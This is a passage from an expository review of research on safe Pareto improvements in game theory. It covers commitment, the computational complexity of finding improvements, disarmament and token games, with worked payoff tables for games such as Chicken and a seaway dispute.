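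A pairing φ yields a unilateral SPI for Player i if it meets three conditions. First, it must be Pareto-improving. Second, for every other player j, there must be a positive mⱼ and a constant bⱼ such that uⱼ(φ(a)) = mⱼuⱼ(a) + bⱼ for every outcome a of Ḡ, because j's utilities will not be adjusted. Third, after Player i restricts her own actions, repeated removal of dominated actions must leave exactly the partner actions. The Demand Game's pairing fails the third condition when one country acts alone, because the other country's armed actions are not removed.

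Unilateral SPIs are easier to arrange because only one player needs a representative whose instructions others can trust. Player 2 could tell his robot to play normally, or he could choose an action himself after seeing Player 1's instruction.

### Why not commit to whatever is best for oneself?

If only Player 1 can make commitments, it is not obvious why she should care about safety for Player 2. She could order her robot to play R1. Player 2's best reply is F1, which gives him 3 and her 5 every time. Under the SPI, she gets 5 only if both robots choose Project 1. If she can also commit to a random choice, she can do even better. Suppose her robot plays T1 slightly less than three-fifths of the time and R1 otherwise. F1 is still Player 2's best reply, but now she averages about 5.6 and he averages about 1.2. Game theorists call a player who exploits commitment this way a Stackelberg leader.

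Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the Stackelberg view is right in many cases, but they reply that a leader often cannot count on the other players to choose their best response to her commitment. Player 2 can answer R1 with tight control, which lowers his payoff by 3 points and leaves both players with 0. If Player 1 thinks this is likely enough, committing to R1 is a mistake. For instance, if she expects that the robots would both choose Project 2, the SPI would give her 3, and committing to R1 is worse for her than the SPI if the probability of retaliation exceeds 2/5.

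Player 2 might be willing to hurt himself in this way for several reasons. He may be unable to give his robot a new utility function but able to make a cruder commitment, such as a promise to punish any "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves him worse off. He may already have such a commitment, since many people's sense of fairness and desire for revenge have the same effect. He may also expect to deal with others later and want a reputation for resisting coercion. But a reputation for accepting SPIs would help him, because other players would then offer them.

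Oesterheld and Conitzer's evidence that people punish unfair commitments comes from experiments on the Ultimatum Game, in which people often reach an equal split. The equal split is also the symmetric equilibrium of a version in which both players move at the same time, so people often act as if moving first gave the proposer no advantage. The experiments support the claim about people, but they don't show how often companies or software would punish unfair commitments.

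A player who punishes only losses has no reason to punish an SPI. The commitment to R1 is more ambiguous because nobody knows what the default outcome would have been. Player 2 gains a point from it if the robots would have agreed on Project 1 and loses a point if they would have agreed on Project 2. If Player 2 was counting on Project 2, Player 2 may see the commitment as theft even if Player 1 sincerely considers it generous.

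### How hard the search is

Finding the pairing is the only slow step in the search. A computer can quickly reduce a game and quickly check a proposed pairing. Deciding whether an SPI exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be verified quickly given the right evidence. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem is also NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP, even for two players, so no method is fast for every game unless P = NP. The problem is still NP-complete if the players want a strict SPI, a unilateral one, or one that is both.

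Their proof uses a problem about directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. One can write a graph as an adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row j and column l if an arrow runs from j to l, and a 0 otherwise. Here is a small graph whose three arrows form a circle:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | – | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | – |

And here is a larger one with four points and five arrows:

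| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The subgraph isomorphism problem is to decide whether each point of the small graph can be paired with a different point of the large graph so that every arrow in the small graph has a counterpart in the large one. Pairing 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with D works, since the large graph has arrows from A to B, B to D and D to A. Of the 24 possible pairings, only this one and its two rotations work. In the matrices, each entry of the small one must be no greater than the entry at the paired position in the large one. If the entries are Player 1's payoffs, this is the condition u₁(φ(a)) ≥ u₁(a) from step 2 of the search.

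Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the two graphs into a game built like the Temptation Game. By default, Player 1's dominant actions lead the representatives to a block of the table that contains the small matrix. If she gives up those actions, Player 2's representative moves to a block that contains the large matrix in response. An SPI has to fit the first block into the second.

The construction represents each point of a graph by a row and a column, and a pairing could send these to different points. To prevent this, both players get 2 on the diagonal, where the row and column represent the same point, and Player 2 gets only 1 elsewhere. If a pairing sent row 2 to row B but column 2 to column D, for example, the outcome (2, 2), worth 2 to Player 2, would become (B, D), worth 1 to him, so the pairing would not be acceptable. Extra actions in both blocks rule out pairings that mix the blocks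 and ensure that a successful pairing is a strict improvement. The game therefore has an SPI exactly when the small graph fits inside the large one. Checking whether one graph fits inside another, known as subgraph isomorphism, is NP-complete, so deciding whether a game has an SPI is at least as hard.

The difficulty depends mainly on how many actions remain after the reduction. Let m be the number of actions in G, counting all players, and l the number in Ḡ. Each of the l actions has at most m possible partners, so there are at most mˡ pairings to test, and Oesterheld and Conitzer bound the running time by O(mˡ). In the Demand Game, m = 8 and l = 4, so there are at most 4,096 pairings, though only 144 of them match each country's remaining actions with distinct actions of the same country.

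Large games are manageable when dominance removes nearly all the actions. If two players start with 50 actions each and two each survive in the reduced game, there are about 6 million pairings, which a computer can go through quickly. If ten each survive, there are about 10³³, which is too many to test one by one.

Allowing the players to merge duplicate actions or use the trivial correspondence doesn't change the complexity. Listing every SPI can be harder than finding one, because a game may have exponentially many. These results assume that the payoff table is given in full. If a compact formula describes the payoffs instead, even finding the dominated actions can be difficult, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that finding SPIs becomes harder too.

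### Promising not to use certain actions

A utility-function SPI requires others to believe that a representative pursues its assigned utilities. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a commitment that is easier to verify, in which a player promises not to use certain actions and otherwise plays in her own interest. They call this disarmament, a term from earlier work by Deng and Conitzer. Anyone who sees the game played can tell whether the player kept her promise, so a court or the threat of a lost reputation can enforce it. Several players can also disarm together, each on condition that the others do the same.

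Every disarmament leaves a subset game with the original utilities, so altered instructions can produce any SPI that disarmament can. Disarmament often achieves less, because the remaining actions must already have suitable payoffs. In both the Demand Game and the Complicated Temptation Game, the only useful pairing leads to a block whose true payoffs are not isomorphic to those of Ḡ. Both games also lack an outcome good enough for a simple SPI, so neither has a disarmament SPI. The Temptation Game has a disarmament SPI because Player 1 only has to give up T.

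Sauerberg and Oesterheld's own example, a contract negotiation, relies on isomorphism. Alice and Bob each make a low, medium or high demand. Higher demands bring better terms, but the negotiation goes badly if one side makes a high demand and the other makes a medium or high one. Alice is a contract lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible and so worth less overall.

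By default, Alice uses loopholes, because they pay her more whatever Bob does. Bob then insists on a simple contract, because a low demand in a simple contract gives him more than any demand in a complicated one. The size of each side's demand remains open. In the table below, Alice chooses the row, and each cell shows the default payoffs followed by the payoffs from a complicated contract without loopholes:

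| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **High** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Every payoff rises by 1, so the two games are isomorphic. Alice and Bob bargain as hard as they would have by default, and both do better however the negotiation goes.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld write that Alice can bring this about alone by publicly promising not to use loopholes, if breaking the promise would damage her standing enough among her and Bob's friends. Bob would then have no reason to insist on a simple contract. But with the payoffs in their table, he gets the same from both kinds of contract when there are no loopholes, so strict dominance doesn't remove the simple contracts. If he still insisted on one and both sides made low demands, Alice would get 2 instead of her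 default 3. The example works if Bob promises in return to accept a complicated contract, which doesn't lower his payoff, or if complicated contracts are worth slightly more to him than in the table.

Even checking a proposed disarmament can be difficult. Someone who proposes a utility-function SPI can supply the pairing, which others can test quickly. A proposed disarmament lists only the actions to give up, so the players may have to work out whether the two reduced games are isomorphic. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this check is as hard as graph isomorphism, which means deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their points. Most researchers believe that this problem has no fast general solution but is easier than the NP-complete problems. Checking for a simple SPI is fast because it only requires comparing payoffs.

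The result holds even with only two players, one of whom gives up a single action. The proof takes any two games and builds a larger game that reduces to the first by default. If Player 1 gives up one particular action, the larger game reduces to the second, with a small bonus for both players in every outcome. Apart from some extra actions that the construction needs, giving up that action is an SPI exactly when the two original games are isomorphic.

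Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even for two players when only one of them disarms. The number of possible disarmaments grows exponentially with the number of actions. If the players agree to give up at most a fixed number of actions, there are far fewer, and the problem is again only as hard as graph isomorphism. With 20 actions in total and a limit of two, for example, there are at most 210 disarmaments to check.

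Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the task is no easier for a player who disarms alone and cares only about her own payoff. Finding a disarmament that is certain to be better for Player 1, whatever it does to Player 2, is also NP-complete, and checking a given one is also as hard as graph isomorphism.

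## Finding an improvement through an announcement game

Altered instructions and disarmament usually work by moving play to actions that the players would otherwise avoid. In Symmetric Chicken neither driver has such an action, so neither method helps. A token game gets around this by inventing new actions. Two drivers could use one as follows:

1. They agree on the symbols that each may announce, say "D" and "S", and on a rule that assigns a lottery over the outcomes of G to every pair of symbols.
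2. Each driver privately writes down one symbol, and both turn over their papers at the same time.
3. They draw an outcome of G from the lottery that the rule assigns to the two symbols.
4. They carry out that outcome, as they promised in advance.

The announcements are cheap talk, which means that on their own they don't affect payoffs or bind anyone. They matter only because of the promise. The lottery may give one outcome probability 1, and the rule need not match the symbols' usual meanings, so "D" against "D" can lead both drivers to swerve.

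The rule can promise only those payoffs that some lottery over G's outcomes provides on average. These are the feasible payoffs:

F = {Σₐ p(a)u(a) : p(a) ≥ 0 for every outcome a, and Σₐ p(a) = 1}.

In Symmetric Chicken, F is a triangle with corners at (−9, −9), (5, 1) and (1, 5). If both drivers swerve, their payoffs are (3, 3), the midpoint of the edge between (5, 1) and (1, 5). All payoffs on that edge add up to 6, the highest total the drivers can get, so they are all Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs.

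This is a stricter standard than being Pareto-optimal among the outcomes. Suppose a game has only three outcomes, with payoffs (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2). The outcome (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal among them because each of the others is worse for one player, but a coin toss between those two gives each player 3 on average.

### When representatives make the announcements

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider token games in which representatives choose the symbols and pursue assigned utilities. In Symmetric Chicken, the players could use this rule:

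| Announcements | What the drivers then do | Utilities the representatives pursue | Players' real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D, D** | Both swerve | −9, −9 | 3, 3 |
| **D, S** | Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **S, D** | Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **S, S** | Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

To the representatives, this is Chicken with new names for the actions. By the isomorphism assumption, they announce D whenever they would have dared and S whenever they would have swerved. A driver who would have got 5 still gets 5. If both would have dared, each gets 3 instead of −9.

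The players can replace the crash without changing anything else, because the representatives' incentives depend only on the assigned utilities. They could also replace it with a different point on the edge between (5, 1) and (1, 5). They cannot improve the other three outcomes, which already lie on that edge.

By the same reasoning, **a strict SPI of this kind exists exactly when some outcome that has a chance of occurring in G is not Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs.** The players can then replace that outcome with a better lottery and keep the rest. Otherwise, replacing any possible outcome with something better for one player makes another player worse off.

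Finding an improvement in the Demand Game no longer requires the unarmed actions. Even if the two countries could only choose between DM and RM, their parliaments could rule that two announced demands lead to (RM, RM), which gives each country 1 instead of −3.

Checking the condition is also easy. Take an outcome with payoffs y, and look for the lottery p that solves this problem:

- maximise Σᵢ (Σₐ p(a)uᵢ(a) − yᵢ), the players' total gain over y,
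- subject to Σₐ p(a)uᵢ(a) ≥ yᵢ for every player i, so that nobody loses.

If the maximum is above zero, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal, and p is a lottery that could replace it. This maximisation is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The players solve at most one such program per outcome, whereas finding a utility-function SPI is NP-complete.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's test assumes that the players know which outcomes have a chance of occurring. Players who know only Ḡ can run the test on every outcome of Ḡ. They may then replace an outcome that would never have occurred, but doing so has no effect.

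### What safety costs

The players don't have to estimate probabilities to use an SPI, but someone who has probabilities may want to know what the players give up by using one. Suppose the default gives the players expected payoffs d. Any lottery that gives every player a higher expected payoff than in d is an improvement on average. An SPI can achieve only some of these average improvements.

Oesterheld and Conitzer first show that it is enough to consider renamed copies of G in which some outcomes have better payoffs. For each outcome a of G, any token SPI gives the players some average payoffs in the cases where G would have ended in a. A renamed copy of G can use those averages as the payoffs for its version of a. They are feasible because a lottery over lotteries is itself a lottery, and they are at least as good as a for everyone because the SPI never gives anyone less. The renamed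 game therefore has the same expected payoffs as the original SPI. Building it requires exact probabilities, though, so players without them may still have a use for other kinds of token game.

In Symmetric Chicken, suppose the default is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each driver 8/3 on average and leads to a crash one time in 36. An SPI can change only the crash. If the drivers replace it with a point on the Pareto-optimal edge, Player 1 gets between 1 and 5 instead of −9, so her average rises to between 2.94 and 3.06. Whichever point they choose, the two drivers' averages add up to 6. An ordinary lottery could give Player 1 anything from 2.67 to 3.33 without making either driver worse off on average. Requiring safety therefore doesn't reduce the drivers' total payoff here, but it leaves them little choice about how to divide the gain.

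Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 15 describes a set of averages that are safely available in two-player games. Plot Player 1's payoff horizontally and Player 2's vertically, and call the Pareto-optimal part of F the frontier. The theorem uses three lines:

- **L₁:** Find the lowest and highest payoffs that Player 1 might get by default. Go straight up from each to the frontier, and join the two points with a straight line.
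- **L₃:** Do the same for Player 2's lowest and highest payoffs, going right instead of up.
- **L₂:** This is the stretch of the frontier, if there is one, where both players get at least as much as in any possible default outcome.

If L₂ exists, a safe improvement on d is available whenever some point on L₁, L₂ or L₃ is at least as good as d for both players. If L₂ does not exist, L₁ and L₃ must each contain such a point.

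The proof for L₁ moves each default outcome straight up to the line, which raises Player 2's payoff and leaves Player 1's unchanged. Because L₁ is straight, the average of the moved points also lies on it, directly above d. The same argument works for L₃ with horizontal moves. For a point on L₂, the players can fix the payoffs at that point whatever the representatives announce, which is a simple SPI. Mixing these SPIs achieves the average payoffs in between.

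The theorem's sufficient condition requires frontier points directly above Player 1's worst default payoff and directly to the right of Player 2's. Symmetric Chicken has neither, since no point on its frontier gives a driver −9, and the four armed outcomes of the Demand Game also have neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer go too far when they conclude from the theorem that every improvement on average in that four-outcome game is safely available. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country expects 3/4 and war happens one time in 16. A lottery could give both countries more, with 1.2 for Aliceland and 0.8 for Bobbesia. But an SPI can change only the war, and even if Aliceland always got the desert instead, its average would rise to only 17/16, or about 1.06.

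In another of their examples, the safety requirement prevents the players from gaining anything. Each player has a strictly dominated action c, but both get 3 if both play it. Eliminating c leaves a game resembling Chicken, with two pure equilibria whose payoffs are (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the default is equally likely to end in either, each player expects 2. Agreeing to play (c, c) would raise this to 3. But (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs, so no SPI can change them, and each player still expects 2.

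The players lose that extra point only if they agree on the odds. If each is confident enough that they will get 4, both reject (c, c), so the unsafe improvement is not available to them either.

### When the players announce for themselves

The argument so far depends on representatives who treat two announcements of D as a disaster. If the drivers choose the symbols themselves under the same rule, they know that two announcements of D give each of them 3. Announcing D then gives a driver 3 instead of 1 if the other announces D, and 5 instead of 3 if the other announces S. D strictly dominates S, so both announce D and each gets 3. The result is the same as a fixed agreement on (3, 3), which a driver who expected to get 5 would have rejected.

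In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study token games in which the players pursue the payoffs they will actually receive. The players only have to show that they followed the rule, which an observer can check afterwards. They can write their symbols on paper, as above, or use a cryptographic method that locks in each choice before revealing it. For the lottery, they need a source of randomness that everyone can see, such as a coin toss. Two players who don't trust each other's coins can each submit a string of random bits and combine the strings, so the result is random if either string is.

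Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is the Seaway Dispute. Melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's territory, but most of it was unclaimed. Each country can claim the full passage (F) or only the disputed part (P), and can do so by announcement (A) or with its navy (N). If only one country claims the full passage, it provokes international outrage and gets −10, while the other gets 10. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows:

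| | Both claim the full passage | Both claim only the disputed part |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither sends its navy** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Only Player 1 sends its navy** | 8, −1 | 5, 0 |
| **Only Player 2 sends its navy** | −1, 8 | 0, 5 |
| **Both send their navies** | −50, −50 | −10, −10 |

PA strictly dominates both FA and FN, so Ḡ consists of the four outcomes in the last column, which resemble Chicken. If each country expects to win the disputed part and get 5, no fixed agreement will satisfy both, because the most that both can get at once is 3.5.

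The countries can instead agree to play a token game with two symbols, Token PA and Token PN:

| Player 1 announces | Player 2 announces | Payoffs of the matching outcome in Ḡ | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token PA | Token PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Token PN | Token PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Token PA | Token PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Token PN | Token PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v in Ḡ has become 0.6v + 2, so the two games are isomorphic. Every payoff has risen except the 5s, which are unchanged. In both games, a country does better with the navy (or its token) if the chance that the other does the same is below 3/13.

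The extra value comes from the full claims that neither country would have made by default. If Player 1 announces Token PN and Player 2 announces Token PA, the rule assigns a two-thirds chance to (FN, FA) and a one-third chance to (FA, FN). The expected payoffs are (2/3) · 8 + (1/3) · (−1) = 5 for Player 1 and (2/3) · (−1) + (1/3) · 8 = 2 for Player 2. If both players announce Token PN, the result is (PA, PA) or (PN, PN) with equal probability, so a risk of war remains. The countries cannot remove this risk entirely, because a harmless clash would encourage them both to announce Token PN.

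The improvement is safe before the countries draw from the lottery, but not after. A country that would have won the disputed part for a payoff of 5 now has a one-third chance of ending up with −1. This risk gives an expected-utility maximiser no reason to object, because her utilities already reflect her attitude to risk. Players who want their exact payoffs guaranteed need a "pure" token game, in which every pair of symbols leads to a single outcome of G. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the version with lotteries "correlated".

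### Why Pareto-optimal payoffs cannot move

A simple SPI exists in this setting whenever one available payoff pair is at least as good for both players as every outcome in Ḡ, and better for at least one player than some outcome in Ḡ. The players then agree on that pair and don't need the announcements. In the Seaway Dispute, such a pair would have to give each country at least 5.

The interesting token SPIs are isomorphism SPIs. An isomorphism turns each payoff v of player i into

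fᵢ(v) = mᵢv + bᵢ, with mᵢ > 0,

which is a rising straight line. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call these lines together the utility correspondence of the SPI. A set of lines is valid if it turns every payoff vector of Ḡ into an available one, never lowers anyone's payoff, and raises someone's payoff in at least one outcome. Every isomorphism token SPI has a valid set of lines. Conversely, any valid set of lines gives a token SPI, because the players can use the actions of Ḡ as symbols and assign to each outcome the payoffs that the lines prescribe. With two players, the search for an SPI is therefore a search for four numbers: m₁, b₁, m₂ and b₂.

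Three observations show when the search must fail:

- **A Pareto-optimal payoff vector cannot move.** Raising one player's payoff would lower another's, so the lines have to leave every player's payoff in that vector unchanged.
- **A line with two fixed points changes nothing.** If fᵢ(v) = v for two different values of v, then mᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0.
- **A fixed point in the middle also rules out any change.** If v* is fixed, then fᵢ(v) = v* + mᵢ(v − v*). A slope below 1 would lower the player's payoffs above v*, and a slope above 1 would lower those below it. If she has payoffs on both sides, the slope must be 1.

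In Symmetric Chicken, (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) are all Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs. Each driver's line therefore has fixed points at 1, 3 and 5, so it must also map −9 to itself, and no isomorphism SPI exists. There is no simple SPI either, because the drivers cannot both get 5. In the Demand Game, the outcomes worth (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) are likewise all Pareto-optimal, so the countries cannot make war less harmful with a token game that they play themselves, but they can through representatives with altered utilities.

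In the Seaway Dispute, by contrast, every outcome of Ḡ can be improved. The line 0.6v + 2 has a slope below 1 and a fixed point at 5, so it lowers only payoffs above 5. Each country's highest payoff in Ḡ is 5, so no payoff is lowered.

The restriction comes from the players' incentives when they announce. It would disappear if they could prove how they would have played G and promise to base their actions on that. Suppose, for example, everyone knows that each driver has already decided to follow the advice of a different forthcoming paper. The drivers could then agree to swerve if both papers recommend "dare", and neither could exploit the agreement by changing her announcement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such players have an SPI whenever some outcome of Ḡ is not Pareto-optimal, and that they can achieve the same improvements as Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games with representatives.

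### Which two-player games have a token improvement

The fixed-point argument leads to a complete answer for two players who can use lotteries, which is Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Theorem 4.3. Suppose Ḡ contains at least two different payoff pairs. Whether an isomorphism token SPI exists depends on how many of these pairs are Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs, and on where they lie:

| Pareto-optimal pairs in Ḡ | Position of the pair | Does an SPI exist? |
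|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | Yes |
| **One** | Highest or lowest payoff in Ḡ for each player | Yes |
| **One** | Highest for one player, in the middle for the other | Sometimes |
| **One** | In the middle for both players | No |
| **Two or more** | – | No |

If no pair is Pareto-optimal, the players can move every pair a small fraction of the way towards the point where each of them gets her highest feasible payoff. That point is usually not feasible, but a small enough step towards it always is. If a single pair is Pareto-optimal and is the best in Ḡ for both players, they can move every other pair towards it. If the single Pareto-optimal pair is the best for one player and the worst for the other, they can raise the first player's payoffs and leave the second player's unchanged.

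In the uncertain case, the fixed pair gives Player 1 her highest payoff and Player 2 a payoff between his lowest and highest. Player 2's line can't change, so only Player 1 can gain. Suppose the fixed pair is (6, 3) and another possible pair is (4, 1). The players need a lottery that gives Player 1 slightly more than 4 and Player 2 exactly 1. If every lottery that gives her more than 4 also gives him more than 1, they can't keep his payoff on its line, and no SPI exists. If they can make such a change to every pair in which she gets less than 6, an SPI exists.

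If there are two or more Pareto-optimal pairs, both lines have two fixed points, because two different Pareto-optimal pairs always differ for both players. If they differed for only one player, one pair would improve on the other.

Plain token games are therefore of little use in two-player games without strictly dominated actions. In such games, every corner of F belongs to an outcome that the players might reach by default. If the frontier has two or more corners, the outcomes at those corners are fixed and no SPI exists. If it has only one, that corner is the best point for both players, and they can simply agree on it. So token games need unused actions as a source of extra value, though not to serve as symbols.

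The theorem also does not specify the size of the improvement. An SPI may exist only with a tiny step, and the gain may then be small too.

### How hard the search is with lotteries and without

For correlated token games, the search takes polynomial time with any number of players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a linear program whose variables are the slopes and constants of the players' lines and one lottery for each payoff vector in Ḡ. Each lottery must give exactly the payoffs set by the lines, no player may be made worse off, and the objective is to maximise the sum of all gains. An SPI exists if the maximum is above zero. For the Seaway Dispute, the program has 68 variables, four for the lines and 16 probabilities for each of four payoff pairs.

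A linear program cannot constrain a slope to be strictly positive, so its solution may include a slope of zero, which would give a player the same payoff in every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld fix this by mixing the solution with a small amount of the original game, which makes the slope slightly positive and preserves the improvement.

For the same reason, there may be no best isomorphism SPI. Suppose one pair is the best for both players. Moving the other pairs 90% of the way towards it is good, moving them 99% of the way is better, and they can always be moved closer. But moving them all the way would make every outcome the same, so the new game would no longer be isomorphic to Ḡ.

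Pure token games offer fewer payoffs, but they can still work when disarmament doesn't. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Ḡ has payoffs of (4, 2) and (2, 4) if the robots work on the same project and (1, 1) if they don't. Adding 1 to every payoff gives (5, 3), (3, 5) and (2, 2), and the full game has an outcome with each of these payoffs. The owners can announce projects with tokens and have their robots carry out (R1, F1) or (R2, F2) if the tokens match and (R2, F1) if they don't, which leaves out (R1, F2). Disarmament could not produce this game, because (R1, F2) would remain in the table, with payoffs of 3 and 2.

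Sauerberg and Oesterheld find a pure token SPI by using the fact that two points determine a line. In this example, the new payoffs for (4, 2) and (1, 1) determine both players' lines. The full game has 16 outcomes, so there are 256 ways to choose the two replacements. For each, a computer checks whether both lines slope upward, whether (2, 4) also maps to the payoffs of some outcome, and whether neither player is worse off.

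With n players, at most n + 1 payoff vectors are enough to determine all the lines. If G has |A| outcomes, there are at most |A|ⁿ⁺¹ combinations to try, which is polynomial for any fixed n. If the number of players is not fixed, the running time is quasipolynomial, slightly worse than polynomial. It is no worse because each additional player at least doubles the size of the payoff table.

If the input is a short list of payoff vectors instead of a full table, the problem becomes NP-complete. The proof again uses map colouring, with one player for each region. The available payoffs force each player's line to send 0 to 0.5, and 1 to either 1, 2 or 3. This second value stands for the region's colour. For each pair of regions, the list contains a vector that gives those two players 1 and everyone else 0. If the regions are neighbours, no available vector gives their players the same colour.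 Valid lines therefore exist exactly when three colours are enough for the map.

### If announcing changes what the outcomes are worth

All token games assume that an outcome is worth the same whether the players reach it directly or through announcements. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this may be false in Chicken. In the usual story, a driver who dares earns her peers' admiration by accepting a grave risk. If she wins by writing "D" on paper under a rule that makes a crash impossible, they may not admire her.

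Suppose such a win is worth 4 to her instead of 5. A driver who would have won the real game is then one point worse off, so the token game is not safe. A different lottery can't compensate her without hurting the other driver, because (5, 1) was already Pareto-optimal.

Players with more room for improvement can protect themselves against a small loss from the announcement stage. In the Seaway Dispute, the line 0.6v + 2 keeps a winning country's payoff at 5, so any such loss would make it worse off. The countries could instead use the line v + 1, which is also feasible and gives each of them one extra point in every outcome. The token game remains safe if announcing lowers each country's payoff by the same amount in every outcome, up to 1 point. But if only winners lose payoff, as in the story about the drivers, the payoffs no longer lie on a straight line. The two games are then not isomorphic,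 and the players have no grounds for assuming they would play both the same way.

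## Adding destroyed utility, payments or an outside buyer

When players announce symbols for themselves, each outcome of a token game must give them the expected payoffs of some lottery over G's outcomes. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players also promise to destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or pay an outsider, depending on the symbols. Each kind of promise makes more payoffs available, but the isomorphism requirement stays the same: every player still needs an increasing linear function, fᵢ(v) = mᵢv + bᵢ, that never lowers any of her payoffs.

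### Destroying utility

A player can destroy utility, for example by burning cash. A promise to do this can help when Player 2's line cannot change and every lottery that is better for Player 1 is also better for Player 2. An improvement is then possible only if Player 2 destroys his gain.

This happens in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Hawk-Dove-Crazy game. By default, each player chooses Hawk, Dove or Crazy. Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy and Crazy beats Hawk, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors, though the payoffs vary. Player 1 can also play Superdove, and Player 2 can also play Refrain. If Player 1 plays Superdove and Player 2 plays Refrain, both get 5. If Player 2 plays anything else against Superdove, Player 1 gets −2 and Player 2 gets 12. Refrain is strictly dominated, and Superdove is too once Refrain is removed, so neither is part of Ḡ.

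The payoff pair for (Hawk, Dove) is (6, 2), which is Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs and therefore cannot move. For Player 2, 2 is neither the highest nor the lowest payoff in Ḡ, so his whole line has to stay as it is. For Player 1, 6 is the highest payoff, so her other payoffs can still move towards it. The line 0.5v + 3 moves each of them halfway:

| Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do | Utility destroyed |
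|---|---|---|---|
| **6, 2** | 6, 2 | Play (Hawk, Dove) | None |
| **2, 6** | 4, 6 | Play (Superdove, Refrain) with probability 6/7 and (Superdove, Hawk) with probability 1/7 | None |
| **4, 0** | 5, 0 | Play (Superdove, Refrain) | Player 2 destroys 5 |

For the other outcomes, as in the last row, the players carry out (Superdove, Refrain), which is worth 5 to each, and destroy any utility above their new payoffs. Without destruction, the last row would be impossible, because every lottery that gives Player 1 more than 4 gives Player 2 more than 0.

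Player 2 ends up with 0 in the last row, as he would by default. But once both players have chosen their symbols, he would rather keep his 5 points, and Player 1 loses nothing by letting him. If he expects her to let him, the symbol that leads to this outcome becomes more attractive than the action it stands for, and the two games are no longer isomorphic. Someone therefore has to enforce the promise to give up the points, even though neither player wants it enforced by then.

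Theorem 1 of the paper says which games allow such an improvement. **In a two-player game, an isomorphism token SPI with destroyed utility exists exactly when one of these conditions holds:**

- Ḡ contains no payoff pair that is Pareto-optimal among the feasible payoffs.
- Ḡ contains exactly one such pair, it gives some player her highest payoff in Ḡ, and that player has a lower payoff elsewhere in Ḡ.

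For plain token games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld had found in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that an SPI only sometimes exists if the single Pareto-optimal pair gives one player their highest payoff and the other their middle payoff. With destruction, an SPI always exists in this case. Suppose the Pareto-optimal pair gives Player 1 her highest payoff, and take any other pair in Ḡ. Some lottery improves on this other pair, because it is not Pareto-optimal. If such a lottery gives Player 1 more, the players can use it and Player 2 can destroy his excess. If none does, Player 1 is already getting the most that G can give her, and her line does not change that payoff.

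By the same reasoning, **if a two-player game has no plain token SPI, an SPI with destroyed utility can be strictly better for at most one player.** Destroying utility adds only games in which the other player's line is stuck. In Hawk-Dove-Crazy, for example, Player 2 has no reason to refuse the agreement and no reason of his own to sign it.

Destroying utility produces no new simple SPIs, since players who can agree on a single payoff pair gain nothing by wasting part of it. For isomorphism SPIs, the search is nearly the same as for plain token games, but each lottery in the linear program must give every player at least the payoff on her line, rather than exactly that payoff. This works for any number of players.

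### Payments between players

Payments transfer utility between players without changing the total. Let W(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(a) be the players' total payoff in outcome a, and let W* be the highest total in G. If the players can pay each other, a token outcome can have any payoffs whose total lies between the lowest total in G and W*, because the players can use a lottery over outcomes to reach that total and payments to divide it.

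This assumes transferable utility, meaning one player can give up a point of utility and another receives exactly one point. Money has this property only if all players value an extra dollar equally, however rich or poor they are. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that no player runs out of money.

Adding payoffs requires a common unit, so one can no longer rescale each player's utility separately. In Symmetric Chicken, doubling Player 1's payoffs would make (Dare, Swerve) worth 11 in total, more than any other outcome. By the existence theorem below, this rescaling alone would create an SPI that does not exist in the original units.

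In Chicken with Concede, Player 2 has the extra option of giving Player 1 a payoff of 8 and taking 0 himself. The players can use this option to turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If only Player 1 announces Dare, Player 2 concedes and she pays him 3. If only Player 2 announces Dare, he concedes and she pays him 5. If both announce Swerve, he concedes and she pays him 4. If both announce Dare, they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

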